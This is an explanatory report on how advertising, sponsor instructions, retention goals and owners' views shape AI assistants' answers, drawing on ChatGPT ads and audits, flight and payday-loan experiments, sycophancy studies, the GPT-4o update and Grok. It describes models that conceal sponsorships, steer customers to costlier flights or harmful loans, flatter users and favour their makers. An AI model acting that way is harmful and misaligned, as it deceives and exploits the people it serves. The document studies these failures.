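The traveller can partly find out who earns money from her question, because the main developers have said publicly whether they sell advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October, it offered them in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

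### Ads in assistants at the end of 2026

ChatGPT shows ads only to adults on its Free plan or low-cost Go plan. OpenAI chooses the ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The ads are labelled and appear below the answer, so someone asking about Lisbon might see a hotel chain's offer beneath a list of neighbourhoods. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but cannot read the conversations. They bid in an auction that gives most weight to how well an ad fits the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

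OpenAI has already changed some of these rules. It at first kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, but by August it allowed some health and finance ads. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four rule changes since March. At the end of August, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is only about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users, many of whom did not yet see ads. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so OpenAI has a strong reason to earn more from everyone else.

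In February 2026, The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* reported that Microsoft had run ads and sponsored content in its Copilot assistant since 2023. Google was testing ads in the AI summaries above its search results, but had repeatedly denied wanting them in its Gemini chatbot. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Those ads may appear later and in a different app, so users have little reason to connect them with what they told the assistant. Anthropic promises that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

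Outside researchers have studied how ChatGPT's ads look and who gets them. Emma Lurie and three colleagues ran more than 127,000 conversations using 91 simulated accounts, which represented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers and generally promoted a company rather than a specific product.

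Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of receiving one by 0.98. At that rate, the odds for an account from a $100,000 neighbourhood were a little over a third of those for an account from a $50,000 neighbourhood. The researchers could not tell why. Advertisers may have targeted these groups differently, or differences between the simulated conversations may have attracted more ads.

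### An ad beside the answer, or a payment inside it

When an assistant gives an honest answer with a labelled ad below it, the adviser's bias (b in the hotel example) stays at zero, and the traveller can ignore the ad. But if a hotel chain's payment moves its hotel up the list in the answer, b is above zero, and she cannot ignore the paid part because she cannot tell which part it is.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Lurie and her colleagues' audit supports the promise about layout, but a clear gap between ad and answer does not show how ChatGPT arrived at the answer. To test that, researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, or before and after a company starts advertising, and count how often that company's products appear in the answers. Even a separate ad gives the developer a mild interest in the answer above it, because a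 developer paid per click earns nothing if the answer leaves the user with no reason to click.

OpenAI plans to expand beyond ads below answers, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the "basic starting point" in September 2026, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*. That month the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users click on an ad and chat with a bot representing the advertiser. The furniture retailer Wayfair is taking part. OpenAI labels these chats and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports.

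Some businesses in the United States can also publish such an agent without paying. In Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, an OpenAI executive says the agent behind the free and paid versions should be the same. OpenAI builds it from the business's instructions and product list. The customer therefore talks to a language model that follows a seller's instructions, which is close to what researchers had tested a few months earlier.

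### Flights to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what 23 models do when a company's interests conflict with a customer's. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which require speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the listener needs. They also drew on American law against deceptive advertising.

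From these they derived seven ways in which an assistant could put a sponsor first. It could recommend an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheap one, bring up a sponsored product when the user has already chosen another, or promote it with lies or flowery language. It could hide the sponsorship or a flaw in the product. It could also send the user to a paid service for a task it can do itself, or recommend a sponsor's product likely to harm the user.

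In most of the tests, the models played a travel assistant on a booking website. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines, which the researchers drew at random for each trial so that a model's opinion of particular airlines would not distort the results. One version of the prompt asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights" from these airlines. The researchers meant this as a suggestion that the model could decline.

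A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but with these ranges it would cost more than twice as much on average. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting (whether the model reasoned before it answered).

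Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight over half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked for the cheaper flight by name, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway. The table shows results from both experiments for five of the newer models. The ranges cover different customers and reasoning settings, and the last two columns count only replies that brought up the sponsored flight.

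| Model | Recommends the expensive sponsored flight | Brings it up unasked | Describes it more favourably | Does not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

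Sponsors were chosen at random, so an honest adviser would describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time, and less often given its price. Grok 4.1 Fast did so almost every time, but it also disclosed the sponsorship more often than the other four models. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever favoured the sponsored flight in its descriptions or mentioned the sponsorship. Which model a company judged safest would therefore depend on whether it measured favourable descriptions or disclosure.

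The researchers found no false statements about either flight. On average across all the models, replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out prices 21% of the time, mostly in older or weaker models, but left out the sponsorship 65% of the time. The customer will see the price before she pays, but she may never learn of the sponsorship unless someone tells her. The models may not have been hiding the sponsorship strategically, because the system prompt did not ask them to disclose it, and a real website might label the flight itself.

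Reasoning before answering made a large difference to some models. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the expensive flight to wealthy customers when it reasoned first. Its average with and without reasoning was about 29%, so it must have recommended that flight nearly 60% of the time when it did not reason. Newer and larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

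Wu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to act only in the customer's interest. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently in over 90% of trials. An operator therefore can't assume that telling an assistant to put customers first will cancel its instruction about sponsors.

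### Who gets the expensive flight

The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed wealthy, such as a neurosurgeon, and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poorer, such as a fast-food worker. DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap, at 62 percentage points, while Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost the same. Reasoning before answering widened the gap, mainly because it led models to recommend the sponsored flight to wealthy customers more often.

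These customers differed in more than money. The wealthy ones were going to a concert, on holiday or to see friends, while the poorer ones had to deal with urgent trouble at home or at work. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the reason for the trip. A further test avoids this problem by stating how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000. It also stated the website's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare. Wu and colleagues modelled the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight as

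α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s,

where c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The term α captures the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight whatever the stakes. A larger β means that the model gives more weight to the customer's extra cost as a share of her wealth, and a larger γ means that it gives more weight to the commission. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but under 0.4% for someone with $200,000.

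Most models responded to the customer's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. Gemini 3 Pro's response to wealth (β) was 2.57 and its response to commission (γ) was 0.01, after the researchers put the two on a comparable scale. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of human advisers, a higher commission leads to more bias. In this study, the request to favour sponsors had most of its effect whether the website earned a commission of 1% or 20%. But a website that earns 20% has more reason to make such a request and to word it strongly.

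The neurosurgeon gets nothing for the extra $750 she spends on the expensive flight, and she could have given the money away if she wanted to be generous. So recommending that flight mainly to people who can afford it doesn't seem fair, even though they will miss the money less. Poorer customers weren't fully protected either. When they had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one in 21% of trials on average.

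### Homework and payday loans

In a third set of tests, the system prompt instructed the model to promote sponsors only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Some users wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsors sold study aids. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a study aid in 47% of its replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini never did.

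Other users were short of money for things like rent or a younger brother's insulin. The sponsors were payday lenders, whose small, short-term loans are very expensive and can trap borrowers in debt. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders more than 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next did so every time in some settings. Claude 4.5 Opus, given the same instruction, suggested them in at most 1% of replies. A model that can follow a sponsor's wishes on homework may therefore still not do so on loans.

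The GPT models reversed that order: they never promoted the unnecessary study aids but often promoted the harmful loans. Testing a model on harmless products can therefore give a misleading picture of how it will treat someone in trouble.

### Repeating the experiments

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten newer open-weight models. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment, mixing the customer types and reasoning settings. Their first attempt had three errors in their own code, none obvious from the results.

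In both studies, another language model acted as a judge and classified many of the replies. Maier and colleagues at first limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, or a few dozen words. Judges that reason before answering used up the limit and returned nothing, so the program recorded those replies as unclear. The share of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%, but the researchers had expected about 65% from earlier results.

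Several models also put their answers in a data field meant for reasoning, so the program stored empty replies and never judged the answers. Finally, the judge could read the models' private reasoning, where they had copied the word "sponsoring" from their instructions. It counted this as disclosure to the customer, so the concealment rate appeared to be 3% instead of about 96%. A company auditing its own assistant could easily make the same mistakes, and the first and third would make the assistant look much better than it is.

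After these corrections, the main result held. The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. All ten favoured the sponsor more often with wealthy customers, although the difference was statistically significant in only three of them individually. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

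The α values that the two studies report for GPT-3.5 Turbo match less closely than Maier and colleagues suggest. Maier and colleagues' 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, whereas Wu and colleagues' earlier 0.86 appears to be a probability already. Wu and colleagues also give Claude 4.5 Opus an α of 0 in a test where it apparently never recommended the sponsored flight. If that α were in log-odds, it would mean that the model recommended the flight half the time.

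The exact rates also depend on the judge. Three judges classified the same 1,000 replies and found sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. They disagreed even more about concealment, which one judge found in 5% of replies and the other two in about a third. The large differences between models are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, and the figures for concealment are the least certain.

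For payday loans, Maier and colleagues used a keyword search instead of a judge. It counted 958 promotions in 1,000 replies from the downloadable models and 200 in 200 from the OpenAI models. The search also counted warnings against such loans as promotions. After reading 30 replies, the researchers estimated that this inflated the counts by less than 2%, but a sample of 30 is too small to rule out an error of nearly 10%, even if it contains no miscounts. The rate would still be very high after a correction of that size.

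### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues then tested what customers could do themselves by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message while leaving the sponsor's instruction in place.

| Added request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
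| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

A customer's request for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations and was more effective than anything the researchers tried on the operator's side. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table reduced it to zero.

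The title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's role. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction was nearly as effective without a table. Much of the improvement may have come from giving the model a clear rule that left no room to favor a sponsor. Someone who asks for a neutral table and then lets the assistant choose by its own standards may get less protection, but Maier and colleagues did not test this.

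The rule also suited the problem unusually well, because both flights were in the model's data and the only important difference was the price. But a traveller choosing a hotel may care about noise, charm and the walk to the river, and a biased assistant can describe these in a sponsor's favour even in a table.

Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to limit what sponsors can charge, as they did for air fares. That could help with standard products, but comparison services can have sponsors too. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 US Federal Trade Commission action over rankings that looked objective but depended on what companies had paid.

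The researchers don't think either remedy will help the person who needs rent money. Someone in financial distress can't shop around, and the harm begins as soon as she acts on the recommendation. A table could show her which of two payday lenders charges less, but even the cheaper loan might trap her in debt, and she might do better to ask her landlord for more time. To compare those options, she would already have to know that a loan was a bad idea, which is what she needed the assistant to tell her. Maier and colleagues conclude that her protection depends on how the developer trains the model, and Claude 4.5 Opus's results suggest that a model can be trained to protect her.

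### What a test with invented instructions can show

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the instructions to favour sponsors. The results show what a model is likely to do if an operator gives it such an instruction, but not whether any operator has done so. They are also not evidence that ChatGPT's ads affect its answers, since OpenAI says a separate system places the ads below them. No real customers took part, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have bought the expensive flight.

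Wu and colleagues argue that their wording only encouraged the models to favour sponsors, so a model's choice shows its default attitude to such conflicts. Two other versions of the instruction produced similar results. One told the model to "try to guide customers" towards sponsoring airlines, and the other said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. A new employee would probably take either as an order. Businesses also have legitimate reasons to promote particular products, and a model that refused every such request would be of little use to them. The high rates are therefore partly evidence of obedience, which is itself a risk to the customer because an operator can make an assistant work against her interests with one sentence she will not see.

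The experiments also leave out ways to favour sponsors without instructions in the system prompt. Wu and colleagues mention rewarding the model during training and adjusting its internal activity as it runs. Customers who obtained the system prompt would then find nothing wrong with it. But real operators could lose customers, so they may be more careful than the website in the experiments.

### When an agent does the buying

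When an assistant only gives advice, the traveller can still look at other flights, but an agent that books for her may show her only the flight it has chosen, so she has nothing to compare it with when it asks her to confirm the payment. Sponsors can also aim their ads at the agent instead of having to persuade her.

Agents often get information from outside tools, many of which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef and Montazer (2026) looked for paid ads in these tools' output. They found ads on 0.57% of 101,363 openly accessible MCP services and in 0.04% of 122,656 packages that people install on their own computers. Such ads are still rare, but 173 advertising networks already target agents.

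Agents receive little warning when an ad appears. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and most of the links hid where they led. The ads changed to suit the topic and purpose of the agent's query, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same. On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, without an advertising network. Nearly all the packages with ads contained a code that credits the operator for resulting sales.

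An agent can therefore give biased advice even if its developer sells no advertising and has trained it well. A flight-search tool might return a sponsored fare without labelling it, and the agent might recommend that fare without detecting the sponsorship. If the tool does label the fare, the agent still has to pass the label on. If agents did this as often as Wu and colleagues' models disclosed a sponsorship, about 35% of the time, users would learn about only some 3% of the ads. Pouryousef and Montazer propose that tools mark each paid item in a standard way so that agents can recognise the ads and discount them, but the operators who profit from unlabelled ads would have to cooperate.

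Pouryousef and Montazer measured which ads reach agents, but not what the agents then buy. Wu and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to a purchase, because the customer asked the model to book a particular flight and most models also mentioned the sponsor's flight. The customer could still refuse it, whereas an agent with permission to pay would choose the flight itself.

Sponsorship might affect an agent's purchases less than its recommendations when the user names the flight she wants, since booking a different one would be an obvious failure. It could matter more when she asks for "a nice hotel in Lisbon", because the agent could defend almost any choice. A sponsor would have less influence if she asked for the cheapest hotel within a ten-minute walk of the river with a guest rating above 8, provided that the agent's tools list all the hotels and report their ratings accurately.

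## How retention, self-promotion and owners' views shape answers

An assistant's answers can favour the company behind it even if no sponsor pays for them. Developers want people to keep using the assistant and to think well of their products, and some owners may want it to share their opinions. These interests can shape answers deliberately, when someone writes an instruction or sets a training target. They can also do so as a side effect of training for something else, or because the model learned from text that already had the bias. The risk to the user is much the same in each case, but the remedy differs. A company can delete an instruction in minutes. It has to find the cause of a side effect before it can fix it, and it may have to retrain the model to remove bias learned from its data.

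### How approval turns into agreement

Developers can make an assistant sycophantic without meaning to. Suppose the traveller writes that May is Lisbon's driest month. The assistant could agree and help her pack, or point out that July is drier. People who compare the two answers for the developer may slightly prefer the first, because it is pleasanter or because they don't know Lisbon's climate either. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. If people tend to prefer agreeable answers, the reward model gives those answers higher scores, and training the assistant to get high scores makes it more likely to agree.

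*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves mathematically that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model could already give.

A small bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that before this training the assistant agrees with the claim about May 20% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. In the usual statistical model of preferences, the two answers' scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A common form of the training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e raised to that difference times *k*, where *k* is how hard the training pushes for high scores. The odds of agreeing become

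(0.2/0.8) × 1.5^*k*.

The assistant agrees 27% of the time at *k* = 1, about 65% at *k* = 5, and about 94% at *k* = 10. If the raters had looked up the rainfall and preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same pressure would have made the assistant more accurate. Developers can reduce this kind of sycophancy by using better-informed raters or adding a separate score for accuracy. This is harder when the user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister, because nobody can look up the answer.

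### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, the company scores the model's answers with several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. Each change looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

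OpenAI then missed the problem in its review. Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results from users, a decision it now calls wrong. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which quickly removed much of the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

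*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, presents the flattery as an unintended side effect of trying to make ChatGPT useful and supportive. This is believable, since the company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

Later reporting gives usage figures a larger role. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on a New York Times investigation involving more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Of the many versions of the update that engineers made, one called HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate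 users, but the company gave the figures more weight.

Choosing between versions by how many users return works like another round of training that rewards whatever brings people back, whether better answers or more flattery. The flattery may have begun as a side effect, but OpenAI chose to release it despite a specific warning. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but the return rate alone doesn't show whether users come back for useful answers or for flattery.

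The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew HH and went back to a version from March. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The company was reluctant to go back further because that version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of them would have fallen ill anyway.

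In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When the company prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested again. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. A developer that makes its assistant less agreeable can expect to lose some goodwill, at least from the people most attached to the assistant.

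Whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable is now a legal question. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the company received a subpoena in June for documents on subjects including user retention and sycophancy. Internal documents could show what the company intended, which can't be determined from the model's answers. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable and engaging design encourages users to trust it. No court has established this. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, an OpenAI spokesperson points to the company's age-specific protections and says it will keep improving its safeguards.

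### What flattering advice does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models took the user's side and then tested the effect on people. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions in another collection, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

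The paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of the gaps on the three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47), and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would be about 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and a typical model gave such replies to only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

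The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The results below compare supportive replies with critical ones.

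| | Imagined disputes | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effect on people's own conflicts was smaller, perhaps because they already had an opinion about what had happened. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain this.

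In the live conversations, participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Flattery also raised trust in the chatbot's ability by 8% and trust in its integrity by 9%, measures that correspond closely to competence trust and alignment trust. People therefore took agreement as a sign of loyalty as well as skill, although agreement from an assistant that agrees with everybody is not evidence of either. They often called the flattering chatbot objective or fair. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people mentioned objectivity about as often after criticism as after flattery.

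In the preprint, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The experiments had no neutral version and no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference between the groups may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Some who apologised may also have had little to apologise for, since the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts.

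### Does sycophancy make decisions worse?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which included a group that received no AI advice. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount. Others involved investing, estimating taxes or supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking for up to four minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

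The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Without AI, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. More than four in five of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

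They attribute this to the other 38% of the arguments, which included things people hadn't thought of. Somebody who wants to send the stranger a large amount may already know the reasons for generosity and so learn more from one argument against it than from two in favour. People may also discount praise from a chatbot, as they do an advertiser's claims. But extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit. The more sycophantic version gave supporting arguments 77% of the time and narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. It also made people more certain than the ordinary version did and reduced their errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant.

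Conlon and Schwardmann also question whether the market rewards ever more flattery. Their participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The two studies compared different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. Most people may prefer a supportive adviser to one who calls them unacceptable, and still prefer ordinary friendliness to gushing praise. In that case, competition would keep assistants fairly agreeable without making them steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also put their standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and found similar levels of sycophancy on average and no clear rise over time.

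The tasks were more like a conversation about a fare than one about a quarrel. People deciding how much to invest have little self-image at stake, and participants could earn a bonus for engaging with the chatbot, so they may have listened to its objections more than usual. The conversations were also short, and Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model. Together, the two studies suggest that moderate sycophancy does little harm when the assistant also supplies facts and counterarguments, and more harm when the user wants to know whether she behaved badly and the assistant only tells her that she didn't.

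### Favouring the developer's own products

Someone deciding which AI subscription to buy might ask the assistant she already uses. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how 14 models from five developers handle such questions. They wrote 660 prompts, with help from language models, to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. These included brand bias, which meant making the model's own company or products seem better than they are or rivals seem worse, and user retention, which meant fostering a sense of friendship, particularly by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Three of the 14 models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also judged all the answers.

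| Developer | Models tested | Brand bias | User retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 10–22% | 41–84% |
| Google | 3 | 25–41% | 78–91% |
| Meta | 1 | 26% | 97% |
| Mistral | 2 | 1–8% | 65–93% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 31–64% | 65–95% |

The researchers designed the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the rates would be lower in ordinary conversations. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The judges were not entirely neutral, since Google's Gemini rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other judges did. GPT-4 had the highest rate of brand bias, at 64%, but it was among the best models of its time, and a model that ranks its own maker first may sometimes be right.

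Kran and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that some developers explicitly designed their models to favour their own products, because the same answers could come from training data. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) shows how strong an inherited preference for familiar names can be. In its experiment, three models had to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine from invented brands. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, although nobody had told them to promote it. Choosing a known brand can be sensible, since a real company has a reputation to lose, but if models always do so, they will never recommend a good new product.

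ChatGPT may benefit from the same effect, because people have written so much about it. Researchers could distinguish fame from self-promotion by comparing how often OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models recommend ChatGPT. Fame would raise the rate for all three companies' models, whereas self-promotion would raise it only for OpenAI's. They could also compare versions of one model saved at different stages of training to see when the preference appears. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compares saved versions in this way for brands in general, but its three sets of versions come from a single lab and were trained in much the same way.

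Models may also favour options associated with the identity they are given. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini that they were either ChatGPT or Gemini, then asked them to rate candidates and software associated with one or the other. GPT-4o rated the option matching its assigned identity significantly higher in all 12 tests, and Gemini in 8 of 12. Because the preference changed with the assigned identity, a fixed preference for the real developer's products can't fully explain it.

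The remedy depends on the cause of the bias. If a line in the system prompt praises the company's own products, the company could delete that line. But if the bias depends on the model's name, the company may have to remove the name whenever the assistant compares products, or train the model to judge products without regard to who made them. Developers also have an innocent reason to tell a model about their products, since users ask about features that are newer than its training data. That information could still bias a comparison if the model has no equally recent information about rivals.

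### Owners' opinions and governments' rules

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its search record showed that it looked up Musk's posts about the conflict before answering "Israel". Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk.

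According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Because it could identify xAI as its maker, it searched for the company's or Musk's views to match them. The company changed the system prompt to tell Grok to base its answers on its own analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, the behaviour was a side effect of giving a model its maker's name and a search tool. It is less clear how well the new instruction removes an owner's influence, because an owner can also affect what the model learns in training to treat as sound analysis.

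In an earlier case, someone deliberately instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction in Grok's system prompt in February 2025. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. Users could find it because Grok revealed its instructions and showed its reasoning.

Chinese developers have less choice, because rules that took effect in 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". In practice, this means avoiding or softening answers on subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and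 Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate.

Some of this could come from the training data, since decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese-language internet. But the Chinese models also held back more when the researchers asked in English, which has much more uncensored text available. That suggests deliberate training or filtering as well. A developer in China can't reverse it without breaking the rules, but others can if the model's weights are public. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided.

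A refusal is less misleading than an omission. A traveller in Beijing who asks about Tiananmen Square and gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. If the assistant describes the square's size, gates and museums but leaves out the 1989 crackdown, she may think the account is complete.

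## Whether users notice steering and whether labels help

Users have almost no way to notice an omission. Active promotion should be easier to spot, because the assistant has to describe one product more favourably than the others, and a label can identify that product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether users notice promotion and whether labels help, using 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a real catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, which cost $7.40 on average.

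### One book in five

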